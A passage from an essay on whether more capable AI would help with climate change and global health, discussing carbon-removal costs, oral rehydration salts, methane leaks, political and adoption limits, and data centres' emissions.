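Solar has grown faster than any of these, at around 30% a year since 2010. The model starts with about 9 million tonnes of capacity in 2030, which would reach a billion tonnes by 2050 if it grew 27% a year. Robots that could double the industry every year would reach a billion tonnes in seven years.

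The model also shows why waiting for a superintelligence before building anything would be a mistake. Having ten times as much capacity in 2030 raised the middle estimate for 2050 about sevenfold, while credible promises of future demand changed it by at most 5%. An AI that found a much better filter in 2035 could do more with it if companies already knew how to build and run the plants.

### Cheap solutions that people already have

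Oral rehydration salts have been a cheap treatment for diarrhoea for decades, yet the disease still kills more than 400,000 children under five each year. A course of the salts, with zinc tablets that shorten the illness, costs about 50 cents. The World Health Organization counts around 1.7 billion cases of childhood diarrhoea a year, so the supplies for every case would cost about $850 million, less than the largest technology companies together invested on an average day in 2025.

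Most health workers know that oral rehydration salts work for children with diarrhoea, but few prescribe them. Zachary Wagner and colleagues studied why in an experiment with private health providers in India, published in 2024. Actors visited the providers and described a child with diarrhoea. When an actor asked for the salts, the provider was 27 percentage points more likely to prescribe them. The researchers estimated that 42% of failures to prescribe came from providers wrongly thinking that patients didn't want the salts, while only 6% came from running out of stock and 5% from the profit on other medicines.

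In this case, providers misjudge what parents want, and it took a clever experiment to show how much that matters. Medical knowledge and money are not the main things missing. Encouraging parents to ask for the salts might be a cheap solution, so better thinking can sometimes help with adoption as well as invention. Distribution still costs money, especially in villages without a clinic.

Fixing methane leaks is a similarly cheap way to limit climate change. A tonne of methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the planet about as much over a century as 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The IEA estimated in 2025 that oil, gas and coal companies could prevent about 35 million tonnes of methane emissions a year at no net cost, because the value of the gas they saved would cover the repairs. Over a century, that would reduce warming as much as removing about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide,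 which would cost $1 trillion at Climeworks' present price.

Companies know how to fix methane leaks but don't always know where they are, and AI can help find them in satellite images. The larger problem is that a company may earn more by drilling a new well than by repairing an old pipe, and it seldom has to pay for the warming it causes. The main thing missing is agreement to make companies pay for their leaks. In 2025 the US Congress postponed a fee on them until 2034.

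### Are politics and adoption the real limit?

Cases like these lead some people to think that more intelligence would achieve little. Johnstone (2026), in *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems*, writes that people have for generations had the technology and resources to solve all their major problems, but that the rich and powerful stop them. Elsayed-Ali makes the more moderate argument that many of the technologies for reaching net-zero emissions already exist, and that conflicting economic and political interests hold them back. A breakthrough in fusion or solar cells would leave those interests in place.

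Johnstone's claim is too broad. No amount of generosity would cure Alzheimer's disease today, because nobody knows how. Elsayed-Ali is right that existing technologies could do far more, but their price affects how strongly people resist them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise slow adoption more than greed. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from an invention. Factories took about forty years to get most of the gains from electricity. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The larger gains came after they redesigned their buildings and gave each machine its own motor.

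This is a good reason to expect delays when a solution requires people to reorganise, but some solutions don't. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, largely because homes and businesses wanted cheaper electricity than the grid's. They didn't need a climate treaty, or even to care about the climate. Second Thoughts notes that the political will to protect the climate was also lacking when panels were hundreds of times more expensive.

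Solar power needed a lot of political agreement before it became cheap. Governments in Japan, Germany, China and elsewhere subsidised it for decades, which gave manufacturers enough customers to learn how to make panels for less. Van der Spek and colleagues think capturing carbon dioxide from the air can grow only with similar long-term support.

Buyers also have less reason to pay for air capture than for solar panels. A panel's owner gets electricity, while someone who pays to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Jendrischik reports that Microsoft has bought about three-quarters of all permanent carbon removal so far. The market research firm BloombergNEF expects ordinary carbon credits to sell for only $29 a tonne in 2040, and in its scenario for a market limited to real removal, prices peak at $174. The US government pays a subsidy of $180 a tonne, according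 to the National Center for Energy Analytics, but that covers less than a fifth of Climeworks' current price.

How cheap would removal have to be for one country to pay for it alone? Let D be the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and s the share of that damage that falls on the country. Paying for removal is in the country's own interest if

cost per tonne < s × D

In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted does about $190 of damage. A country that suffers a tenth of that damage would gain by acting alone if removal cost less than $19 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, it would gain only by sharing the cost with a group of countries that together suffer more than half of the damage. At $1,000 a tonne, removal would cost more than the damage it prevented, even if every country shared the cost.

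A low enough price can make agreement unnecessary, but for carbon removal it would have to be extremely low. The $9 minimum for electricity leaves only $10 for everything else, including storage. An AI would probably need both a much better process and very cheap robotic construction to reach that price. It could more easily help with solutions that benefit whoever buys them, such as better batteries or crops.

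### AI's own emissions

Data centres also add to carbon dioxide emissions. The IEA forecasts that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. If every kilowatt-hour emitted 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly what a gas power station emits, the total would be about 0.4 billion tonnes, or 1% of the world's present emissions. Only part of that would come from AI.

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the race to build AGI could bring catastrophic climate change closer, and that there is little reason to think AGI would arrive in time to prevent it. The paper says AI will use 3% of the world's energy by 2030, but the IEA's forecast for all data centres comes to about 3% of the world's electricity, which is a much smaller share of its energy.

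The concern that AGI will come too late to help with climate change is reasonable, since emissions are rising now and nobody can be sure when it will arrive. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a cheap way to cut emissions or remove the gas would still be valuable in 2045, even though it couldn't bring back a melted ice sheet or an extinct species.

Estimates of the emissions AI could prevent are larger than the emissions it produces. In 2025 the IEA calculated that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as running buildings and factories more efficiently, could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated that AI in electricity, food and road transport could cut them by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by then. An investor makes a more general case for AI's climate benefits in Heatmap News' *The Future Climate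 Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026).

These savings are less certain than the emissions because they depend on people choosing to use AI in these ways. In a 2023 trial, Google and American Airlines used AI to predict where planes would form contrails, the streaks of cloud that trap heat. On 70 flights, pilots who avoided those areas reduced contrails by 54%. But the flights burned about 2% more fuel, which the airline pays for while everyone shares the benefit. Carbon removal faces the same obstacle and costs much more.

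In Friedman's *Discussion with Claude on AI and global warming* (2026), the AI model points out that climate research uses very little computing, while most of the growth in emissions comes from commercial products. Savings from better climate research therefore don't justify the emissions from every other use of AI.

Companies could avoid most of this conflict by running data centres on clean electricity. If clean electricity cost 3 cents more per kilowatt-hour, using it for all 1,000 terawatt-hours would add $30 billion a year to their costs. Removing 0.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide afterwards would cost about $180 billion, even if Climeworks meets its target.
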